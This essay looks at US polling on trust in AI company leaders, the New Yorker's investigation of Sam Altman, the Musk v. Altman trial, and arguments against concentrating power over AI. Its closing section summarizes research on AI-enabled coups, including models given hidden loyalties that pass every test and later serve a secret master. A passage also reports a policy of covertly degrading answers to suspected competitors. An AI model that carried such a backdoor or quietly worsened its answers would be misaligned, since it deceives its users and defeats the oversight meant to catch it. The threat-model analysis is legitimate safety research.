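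*Big Tech CEOs*, a study by the reputation consultancy Caliber, used almost the same questions to measure the reputations of companies and of the people associated with them. In all but two cases, the person had a worse reputation than the company. But Caliber got enough answers for statistical significance only for Musk, Zuckerberg and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, so the results are weak evidence of a general pattern.

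OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios notes that the presidency changed parties in between. At least some of the gap probably reflects which party the industry now seems close to, since any news about OpenAI that Democrats saw in those two years was also available to Republicans.

In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult measured trust in institutions by subtracting the share of people who distrust each one from the share who trust it. AI companies scored −14 and large technology companies −18, according to its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026). The federal government also scored below the AI companies, so distrust of the companies does not necessarily mean trust in the government.

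Trust in the companies is much lower when the question is about power. In Anthropic's own survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make the key decisions about AI, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate this distrust. Nearly half of the respondents hoped that AI would cure diseases, which suggests that people can look forward to what the companies might produce and still not want them in charge of it.

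### The technology

Americans, especially young Americans, became warier of AI itself in 2026. Pew Research Center found that just 9% felt more excited than concerned about AI, while 37% felt both equally (Euronews, 2026). Among adults under 30, 55% were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group since Pew began asking. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes cooled in 2026 after improving for two years. The shift was most pronounced among young adults, who grew more skeptical of AI's overall impact, how businesses use it and its effect on jobs (Gallup, 2026). In another Gallup survey, of teenagers and people in their twenties, the share excited by AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year (Axios, *Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026).

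CNBC's results may not represent the whole country, because it surveyed only people under 35, the group whose opinion of AI was falling fastest in 2026.

Older people also have doubts, particularly about speed. In October the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, as Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, found 72% in favor of pausing or slowing AI so that each new model "can be evaluated more carefully". That wording gives respondents a reason to agree, which may partly explain the higher figure. Support was higher still, at 78%, among people who use AI every day, so unfamiliarity with AI does not explain the wish for a slowdown.

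Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) found 46% of Americans favorable to AI and 45% unfavorable in the first days of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Opinion improved even though September's resignations had just put the risk of extinction in the news. One month's change may not last, but it is evidence against the idea that the public is turning steadily against AI. It does not contradict the AP-NORC result from the same month, because people can like a technology and still want it to arrive more slowly.

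### Who should be in charge

CNBC and Generation Lab also asked who should set the rules for AI. The federal government was the choice of 40% of respondents and an independent expert body the choice of 36%, while 8% said AI should not be regulated. Respondents strongly preferred outside rules but were divided over who should write them. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found similar support for regulation in an older sample. In August 2026, 59% of the Americans surveyed wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

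Only 7% of registered voters trusted "big tech executives" most to make decisions about technology policy, including AI, in a June 2025 poll of 541 voters that Public Policy Polling (2025) ran for the Tech Oversight Project. State governments got 28% and the federal government 24%, while 41% of respondents were not sure. The sponsor campaigns against these companies, and "big tech" is an unflattering term, but friendlier wording probably would not have shown broad support for the executives.

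In March and April 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, surveyed 2,000 US adults and weighted the sample to match the national population (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). They asked how important it was for "a responsible entity" to oversee AI systems at or above the human level and check that they are safe. On a scale up to ten, 78% answered six or more and 48% answered ten. The wording inflates the result a little, because almost everyone favors safety and responsibility.

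The next question was whom respondents would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common choice was "none of the above", but more than half of those who picked an arrangement chose one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each got moderate support.

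The survey had no separate "don't know" option, so people without a view and people who trusted nobody on the list both had to choose "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as giving no opinion, but in a question about trust, its plain meaning is that the respondent trusts nobody listed. If that is what people meant, it is a much more serious finding than indecision.

Several findings support the researchers' interpretation. When Public Policy Polling did offer "not sure" on a similar question, 41% chose it, so many Americans have no settled view. *Appendix C*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyzes an earlier survey about AI and finds that non-response, including "none of the above", was associated with signs of inattention, such as finishing unusually fast or slowly. In RAND's own data, people who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely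 to pick one of the listed options, as one would expect if "none of the above" mostly drew people who had not thought much about the subject.

RAND's data also contain a hint in the other direction, that some people who chose "none of the above" may have been deliberately rejecting the companies. The researchers used a regression to estimate how each attitude relates to the choice of manager when the other attitudes are held fixed. For each extra point of importance that people gave to oversight, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, while their odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" fell by about 9%. That drop is small, and it may mean only that people who favor companies care unusually little about oversight.

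The list also had no nonprofit and no body of independent experts, although RAND had just mentioned a nonprofit as a possible overseer in its question about oversight. CNBC's results suggest that many people would have wanted the experts. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), by the AI policy group Fathom, similarly found that Americans of both parties trusted independent experts to create guardrails, while trust in government and industry to regulate AI had stalled. For someone who preferred independent experts, "none of the above" was an accurate answer.

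Most likely the box held a mixture of these people, but the survey doesn't show the proportions. A pollster could find out by offering "don't know" and "I trust none of these" as separate answers. RAND also asked who should *operate* the systems, and a person might reasonably want a company to run a model and a government to inspect it. On either reading, private firms were well short of a majority.

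FLI, the campaign group behind the pause letter, commissioned a survey that asked 2,000 US adults who should make decisions about superhuman AI. Technology companies came fourth, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). A later Fathom survey, *AI Governance*, offered a narrower choice, and 53% wanted shared decisions while 35% would leave them to the companies. The companies get far less support when respondents have a longer list. Agreement was weakest where Fathom made people weigh trust against American competitiveness, the trade-off AI leaders most often present to them.

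### What distrust of a leader may mean

Distrust of AI leaders is less striking given how little young Americans trust other institutions. When Generation Lab asked Americans of the same age, also in August, which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, the most common answer was "neither," at 36% (Axios, *Youth poll*, 2026). In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll*, only 19% of Americans under 30 trusted the federal government to do the right thing most or all of the time. Brookings describes the reaction against AI as continuing a decade of falling trust in technology firms among young people. To show whether people distrust AI leaders more than other executives, a poll would have to ask about both, for example by including the chief executives of a bank and an oil company.

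People who know more about AI do not necessarily trust its leaders more. In 2023 Generation Lab surveyed 216 computer science professors at leading American universities, who presumably already knew who the leaders were. Cyrus Beschloss, who heads the company, said in Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) that the professors were "worried about the intentions of the men running the machines". This suggests that distrust would persist even if everyone knew who the leaders were, though professors are not representative of the public and the survey does not reflect what the leaders have done since.

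The order of questions can also affect answers. Nearly 80% of CNBC's respondents took a negative view of the economy, and 45% expected AI to harm their careers. Respondents who had just answered questions about both might judge an AI executive more harshly, but the press accounts do not give the order of CNBC's questions. RAND's respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI, and the prospect of Chinese leadership, before they chose who should manage the technology. That might have pushed them toward the US government, which makes their preference for partnerships a little more convincing.

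The survey numbers do not support worry about careers as a full explanation for the distrust, although TechRadar points to it and considers the reasons "fairly clear." If 69% of respondents distrust Altman and 45% expect AI to damage their careers, at least 24% distrust him without expecting this. Fear for one's job may still explain why many of the others distrust him, but to show that, CNBC would have to publish how the people who fear for their careers answered about each leader.

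People's trust in those who build AI does not necessarily match their support for the technology. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 2,000 Americans, found that trust in various institutions to develop and manage AI responsibly did not predict whether a person supported developing it. The survey was conducted before ChatGPT, when AI was a more distant matter for most people, and it measured trust in institutions rather than individuals. Still, its finding is a reason not to treat a low rating of Altman as opposition to superintelligence, or a high rating of AI as support for Altman.

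Many of those surveyed may not have had superintelligence in mind. Public First, a research company, found that 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI laboratories were trying to build it, and that only 23% thought trying was a good idea. People who distrust an AI leader may be thinking of their jobs, their children's phones or a nearby data center. Campaigners who cite the CNBC survey as evidence of alarm about extinction are overinterpreting it, because it did not ask about extinction.

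Nearly all of this evidence is American. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, found general support for careful management, regulation and international governance of AI, but low to middling trust in technology companies or governments to do this well. That resembles the American pattern. However, the review covers trust in institutions and has no foreign ratings of Altman or Amodei to compare with CNBC's. Such ratings would be useful because people abroad have less reason to judge these men by the American party they seem to favor.

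## The view that the present leaders are unfit

Surveys can show that people distrust AI's leaders, but not whether the leaders deserve it. Former colleagues, investigative reporters and one of the leaders' rivals have tried to prove that some leaders deserve it. Most of their evidence concerns Sam Altman.

### The argument

People who want different leaders usually reason like this:

1. The heads of frontier companies make decisions that affect everyone, such as how much risk to accept before releasing a model.
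2. Outsiders mostly cannot check what these leaders say, because the companies hold the evidence and choose what to publish.
3. A leader's honesty therefore matters more in AI than in an ordinary business.
4. Some of the present leaders have a poor record of honesty, so other people should take their place.

When the head of an ordinary business lies, customers, auditors and courts often find out while the damage is still small. But if the head of a frontier AI company wrongly says that a model has passed its safety review, others may find out only after its release. At OpenAI, only the board can overrule Altman, and the board depends heavily on what he and his staff tell it.

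In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the reporter Ronan Farrow recalls that in 2023 people in the industry had not decided whether to hold AI executives to the same standard as other executives or to demand unusual integrity "because they hold our future in their hands". He thinks the ordinary standard has since won. But Altman himself had invited the stricter one. According to Farrow's co-author, Andrew Marantz, Altman won over OpenAI's early recruits and backers by telling them that AI might kill everyone and that they could trust him to build it safely. Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join.

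### The New Yorker's investigation

On April 6, 2026, The New Yorker published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, in which Farrow and Marantz set out the fullest case yet against an AI leader. They worked on it for over a year, interviewed more than 100 people, and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. They also had two sets of private documents, written years apart by men who had worked closely with him.

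Sutskever wrote the later set, about 70 pages of memos built from Slack messages and personnel documents. He secretly sent them to other directors in the autumn of 2023, while he sat on OpenAI's board. One memo began with a list of things Altman showed "a consistent pattern" of, and the first item was "Lying", according to Tech Brew. PetaPixel's *Investigation Raises Serious Concerns Over Sam Altman’s Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Sutskever did not think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button". The board soon fired Altman, but he was back within a week.

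The earlier documents are private notes that Dario Amodei kept over several years at OpenAI, before he left to found Anthropic. He had reached much the same conclusion as Sutskever and wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker's description of the two men's papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

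The allegations about safety approvals matter most, because outsiders have to take statements about such approvals on trust. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* summarizes two of them. In the first, Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, which turned out to be wrong when a director asked for the paperwork. In the second, according to Sutskever's memos, Altman played down the need for a safety approval to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and cited the company's general counsel. Murati asked the general counsel, who was "confused where sam got that impression".

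Murati has since told what appears to be the same story under oath. In a video deposition played in court in May, she testified that Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Altman disputes some of the episodes in the article and does not recall others, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. An honest misunderstanding could explain either safety incident by itself. A lawyer's confusion does not prove that Altman lied, and Murati can testify to what he told her but not to what he believed. Still, in both cases he described a safety check as finished or unnecessary, and a colleague who asked for confirmation, as the public could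 not have done, was unable to get it.

Other accusations concern power and money. Amodei had put a promise in OpenAI's charter that if another project came close to building AGI safely, the company would stop competing with it and start helping. The magazine reported that Altman misled him about a provision in OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft that would have overridden that promise.

Farrow and Marantz also reported that OpenAI's leaders once considered a plan to have the rival governments of the United States, China and Russia bid against one another for AGI. Some employees threatened to quit. OpenAI says that this was one of many ideas it considered for a time, and that nothing came of it. According to Marantz, one defense was that the company had talked about giving the technology to these governments, not selling it. That is an odd defense, since the employees were worried about who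 would get the technology.

A more recent example is easier to check because part of it was public. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Altman said publicly that he stood with Anthropic, but Marantz says he was privately negotiating with the Pentagon for the same contract, which OpenAI then got. Altman said in March that he had been trying to calm the dispute, but he admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

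Some of the stories are much less serious. Altman apparently told colleagues that he was a champion table tennis player, but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. He says this was probably a joke. Another time, he called Amodei and his sister Daniela into a room and accused them of working against him, naming another executive as his source. When that executive came in and denied having said it, Altman denied having made the claim, according to someone who was there. The table tennis story is not a reason to remove anyone from a job, but Farrow includes such details because so many people told him that they could not rely on what Altman said, even when he had nothing to gain.

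The magazine reported similar complaints from earlier in Altman's career. Senior employees at Loopt, his first company, asked its board to fire him. Sources also said that Y Combinator, the startup investor he led next, removed him because its partners no longer trusted him. Y Combinator's leaders deny this and say they only asked him to choose between their firm and OpenAI. Altman also denies that they fired him.

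OpenAI dismissed much of the article as "anonymous claims and selective anecdotes sourced from people with clear agendas", and said that most of the events were already known. The second objection is partly fair. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) had already described the doubts of Murati, Sutskever and the Amodeis, and the blogger Manton found "very little new" in the article (*Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, 2026). But the memos and notes are not anonymous, since Sutskever and Amodei wrote them at the time of the events, when they saw Altman every day.

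Altman replied at more length on his blog after the firebomb attack on his home. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him calling himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". He wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict-averse", which had caused great pain for him and OpenAI, and he apologized to the people he had hurt. Farrow finds this explanation believable. A man who hates conflict may tell each person what they want to hear and half believe it himself. That makes him easier to forgive, but it does little to reassure anyone who needs accurate information from him about a dangerous model.

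OpenAI's board has defended Altman more firmly. In 2024 two of the directors who had fired him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying". Their successors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers rejected this, citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale that drew on dozens of interviews, as The Decoder reported. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) says the review found that the old board had not acted out of concern about the pace of AI development or about what OpenAI told investors, customers or business partners. This answers part of the charge, but the old board's stated reason for firing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board itself, and the finding as summarized does not cover his statements to directors.

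### Musk v. Altman

Three weeks after the article appeared, witnesses began telling much of the same story under oath in a court in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it about $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning its charitable mission. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the two men had stolen "a charity". Musk first sued in February 2024, and OpenAI countersued in 2025, accusing him of trying to slow down a competitor.

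Musk wanted $134 billion in damages and OpenAI's return to a nonprofit structure, according to Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*. Shortly before the trial, he asked the court to give any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from its board. He also sued Microsoft, which had a license to OpenAI's technology. The University of Sydney's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman* explains that Musk understood the founding agreement to bar OpenAI from licensing AGI commercially. If Musk had won, OpenAI's plans to go public would probably have been wrecked, and Altman might have lost his job.

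Musk testified first, from April 28 to 30. He complained that OpenAI had used his "essentially free funding" to build an $800 billion company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to afford the race against Google DeepMind.

Musk's own credibility suffered under cross-examination. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether xAI had trained its Grok model on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Musk said that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt pressed him on whether that meant yes, Musk said, "Partly." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified on May 11 that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any promise.

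Altman's honesty also came up, mainly through Murati's deposition. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees had already asked the court to hear them. One called Altman "a person of low integrity" and wrote that he had lied to staff about how much he knew about the non-disparagement agreements that embarrassed OpenAI in 2024. Altman had said he did not know about their equity clause.

The jury heard little about whether any of these men could build superintelligence safely. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the trial. She was also impatient with Musk's suggestion that he was the safer guardian, and told the lawyers that some people would probably rather not trust him with humanity's future. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) gives equal attention to another weakness in his case, which is that he runs a for-profit rival to OpenAI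 and so was asking jurors to distrust a motive he shared.

The case ended on May 18, when nine jurors found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

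The Decoder (2026) points out that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and never reached the accusations. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!", but the verdict supports neither that claim nor Altman's honesty. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He would first have to overturn the finding about the time limit, and even then the most likely result would be a new trial.

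Commentators criticized both sides in the trial. Hayden Field, who covered it for The Verge, concluded that the wrong people are leading AI. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) described an industry dominated by the power struggles and profit motives that its leaders had once warned about. Semafor concluded before the verdict that "everybody lost", because the trial exposed so many embarrassing e-mails, texts and diary entries. It also noted in OpenAI's favor that the charity Musk called stolen has vastly more resources than when he left.

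Outside the courthouse, protesters denounced both Musk and Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, who called the trial "a funny microcosm" of a moment in which companies run by people like them, rather than a government, lead the development of such an important technology. Egypt Independent complained that the lawyers argued over whether Musk, OpenAI or Microsoft should have great power over humanity's future, with Google, Meta and Anthropic as possible alternatives, and that nobody in the room proposed anything else. It was not the court's job to do so.

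### Complaints about the other leaders

OpenAI argues that **Musk** wanted the power he now accuses Altman of abusing. Early in 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a commercial arm or by merging it into Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board. Altman has written that he is proud of resisting the "unilateral control" Musk wanted. Musk says he backed OpenAI to counter Google's near-total dominance of AI. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he now thinks the plan backfired and sped up the race. Opposing Google's dominance does not explain why he needed personal control, although he may sincerely have thought that he was the only person who could be trusted with it.

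Musk's conduct as a critic also bears on the case against Altman. Farrow says that people working for Musk, some of them paid by him, circulated dossiers containing accusations against Altman that the reporters found no evidence for. Musk declined an interview, though other intermediaries of his responded to the magazine's fact-checkers. OpenAI describes a "smear campaign" and accuses Musk of acting out of jealousy. The quarrel has continued since the trial. *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the two men launched competing models a day apart in July and accused each other of scamming investors. Neither accusation carries much weight without independent evidence.

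OpenAI also alleges that Musk coordinated with Mark Zuckerberg to undermine it, though OpenAI is a competitor of both men. Court filings in 2025 showed that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about joining a bid for OpenAI, but neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed on.

Critics' complaint about Zuckerberg's judgment is better documented. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages erroneous and removed them. Reuters also reported, citing two people, that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious with chatbot companions and complained that safety restrictions made them boring. Meta would not comment on that. These reports are evidence of how he weighs safety rules against a product's popularity, though they don't directly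 concern superintelligence.

Critics of **Amodei** point to a gap between his principles and his business. He has repeatedly warned against letting authoritarian governments gain power through AI. In July 2025, Wired published a message in which he told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it", but wrote that it is hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He argued that Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier, and that taking an investor's money differs from giving the investor control over the technology.

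The distinction is real, but some of Altman's critics consider his own fundraising in the Gulf a danger to national security, and Farrow grants that raising money there has become standard in Silicon Valley. Anyone who counts it against Altman should count it against Amodei too, while allowing for how much each man raised and what he promised in return. In Amodei's favor, he told his staff about the compromise plainly, the opposite of what he and Sutskever accused Altman of doing.

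Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai have attracted far fewer personal complaints. Hassabis may be more trustworthy than Altman, but nobody has published an investigation of him on the scale of the one into Altman, which drew on more than 100 interviews and years of colleagues' private notes. In 2015 Hassabis was the leader others feared. Axios reports that Musk was "obsessed" with the idea of Hassabis and his bosses at Google dominating AI, while Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases.

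### How strong the case is

Farrow and Marantz acknowledge that they found no single decisive proof against Altman. Marantz reasons that if the memos had contained such proof, it would have become public long before. They found a pattern instead, which can be better evidence than one dramatic incident because an innocent explanation is less likely to account for thirty incidents than for one.

This holds only if the incidents are reasonably independent. People who already distrust a boss tend to read an ambiguous remark as a lie, and they share their suspicions with each other. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that Murati had supplied him with screenshots for his memos, so his evidence and her testimony overlap and should not be counted separately. Amodei's notes are more independent, because he wrote them years earlier and left the company well before Sutskever turned against Altman.

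Several of the accusers now compete with OpenAI. Amodei runs Anthropic, Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, Sutskever founded his own AI company, and Musk has xAI. OpenAI is right that these people have "agendas", but the dates weaken the objection. Amodei and Sutskever wrote their complaints while they still worked at OpenAI, and at the time a fall in the company's value would have cost Sutskever a great deal. Rivalry may explain why some documents reached reporters in 2026, but it cannot explain why the two men wrote them. Ambition inside the company might, since both had disagreed with Altman about how to run it. Musk's claims deserve the most skepticism, because he asked a court to remove the head of a competitor.

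Altman also has many defenders. Tom's Guide's *'Almost a sociopathic lack of concern'* notes that some colleagues credit him with OpenAI's growth and describe him as highly effective at the speed the industry requires. When the board fired him in 2023, his supporters wrote a public letter demanding his return. This support is good evidence that he is an able chief executive, but weaker evidence that he tells the truth about safety. A company can grow fast under someone who does not, and employees who own shares have reasons to want a leader who raises money well.

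Farrow's own verdict is milder than the reactions to his article. He did not come away thinking Altman is a villain, and he suspects that Altman often believes what he says when he says it. Farrow distinguishes critics who think Altman is a danger to humanity from those who see only bad management, and he leans toward the latter. The public evidence better supports that view. It gives a board strong reason to demand written proof of anything Altman says about a safety check, but it does not show that he would knowingly release a model he expected to cause a catastrophe.

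Even if the harsher critics are right that Altman should go, his successor would have the same powers and face the same investors and competitors. If OpenAI fell behind as a result, another company would take the lead. Replacing him could still help, because a more candid chief executive would give the board and OpenAI's safety staff better information, and the staff might then catch a dangerous model that they would otherwise miss. This would help more if the main danger is ordinary mistakes inside one company than if it is the race between companies.

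Some people who distrusted a leader have also responded by founding their own company. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they did not want Google and Hassabis to reach AGI first. Amodei thought Altman was the problem, so he left OpenAI and started Anthropic. Musk started xAI after falling out with Altman. Each founder believed that AI would be safer in his hands, and each added a competitor to the race. Musk now says that OpenAI's founding and Anthropic's split from it had this effect. Removing a leader would not add a competitor, but outsiders cannot do this, and three of the four directors who fired Altman in 2023 lost their seats.

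It is also hard to recognize a trustworthy leader in advance. In 2015 Altman was the one who talked about safety. Musk gave him money, and Sutskever and Amodei went to work for him. All three were experts with good reason to judge him carefully, and all three later concluded they had misjudged him. If the public chose AI's leaders by character, it would have to judge them better than these three did, mostly from interviews and blog posts.

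Some critics have lost interest in the leaders' personalities. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. She has a point about public attention, but evidence that a chief executive misreported a safety review is also one of the best arguments for regulating his company.

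In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus treats the investigation as a reason for outside review, and asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Many people who admire Amodei or Hassabis would also hesitate to let either of them make that decision alone.

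## The view that no small group should hold this power

Many critics of the AI leaders would object to anyone holding such power, because even a good leader can change, be replaced or be wrong.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, argues in *Extreme power concentration* that a leader whose power is secure has little reason to keep serving other people. He would be tempted to abandon their interests whenever they became inconvenient, and he would face no consequences if he did. Even if he resisted, he would eventually leave, and his successor might be worse. He could also do great harm by being sincerely mistaken. Many Romans whose neighbors thought them decent kept slaves, and Hadshar asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy.

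A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows how this view differs from a complaint about the executives' character. Anthropic had adopted a policy that allowed it to worsen its AI's answers without telling users if they seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers protested, and the company backed down. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was not satisfied. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he writes, "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." He considers many leaders of the frontier companies thoughtful and serious, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system".

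The objection is to power without an effective check, so a good enough check would resolve it. Judges and central bankers also hold power over people who never chose them, and most people accept this because someone else can review their decisions or eventually replace them.

### Someone other than Google

OpenAI's founders held a version of this view before the company existed. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The message appears in *OpenAI email archives*, which consists mostly of exhibits from Musk's lawsuit.

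Google had bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, the year before. Musk later told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, used to talk about AI safety late into the night, and that Page did not take it seriously enough. In a February 2016 e-mail, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was a competitor of DeepMind, and he gave no evidence for this claim in the e-mail.

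In June 2015 Altman proposed that OpenAI build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He suggested that five people govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and himself. A foundation would use the technology for the good of the world, and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all".

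The first plan for distributing the power of AI left the hard questions to four billionaires and Altman. The laboratory did not yet exist and had to start with some board, and nobody could have known that it would matter so much. But Altman's message did not mention anyone who could overrule the five.

By November the proposed board had become Altman, Musk and Sutskever, plus two outsiders whom the board would elect. The board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Three days before OpenAI's launch on December 11, Altman drafted an opening paragraph for the announcement saying that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The following April, Musk wrote that the wise course was to make sure AI's power was "not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

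### "AGI dictatorship"

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars, more than they could raise as a charity, and began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares and the job of chief executive. On September 13 he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He pictured a board that would grow to perhaps 16 members, on which he would have 25% of the influence.

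A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an e-mail with the subject "Honest Thoughts". OpenAI (2024) published the full text in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The two men told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but they feared that as AGI came closer he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

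Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and said that they feared it too. They wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They did have doubts about Musk, because he had insisted on being chief executive while also saying that he hated the job. But the words "if you chose to" make this an argument about structure, which would have applied even to a man they trusted completely, since he might one day choose differently.

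Musk had apparently reassured them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it. Threatening to resign would then give them less leverage, since the project would depend on them less.

In the same e-mail, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and "How does it connect to your political goals?" They also admitted that the prospect of money in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

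Musk ended the talks that day and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But notes quoted in the discussion of the *OpenAI email archives* record that he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, found their messages "childish at times", and wanted ten days away to think.

OpenAI published the e-mail in December 2024, when it was fighting Musk's lawsuit and wanted to show that he had sought control for himself. But the e-mail also embarrasses Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported the doubts about both men, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* led with those about Altman. The court's copy and OpenAI's differ only by a few words in a sentence about a non-solicitation agreement.

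Altman later got the job Musk had wanted, but without majority ownership and with a board that could dismiss him. Sutskever and Brockman's test still applies to him, because it depends on what he could do if he chose to, however good his present intentions are.

### Why AI could remove an old check

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to close a parliament needs troops who will obey, and officials who dislike an order can quietly fail to carry it out. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check, because a leader with enough AI labor could replace the people who might have refused.

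A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, explains why refusal has been so effective. Political scientists model a coup as a coordination problem, in which each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do, so the plotters fail if enough people expect them to fail. AI agents that simply obey would not have to guess what anyone else would do.

The same holds for less violent kinds of power. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Hadshar notes that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Anyone who wants to do something that large has to convince many people that it is good, or at least acceptable, but would not have to convince an AI workforce.

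Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar emphasize loyalty and access. An army might openly train its AI systems to obey one head of state instead of the law. A developer might also give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally in every test but later acted for whoever it was secretly loyal to. If that model helped to build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on. A coup might not need many such systems. Hadshar points to cases in which a few battalions took over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

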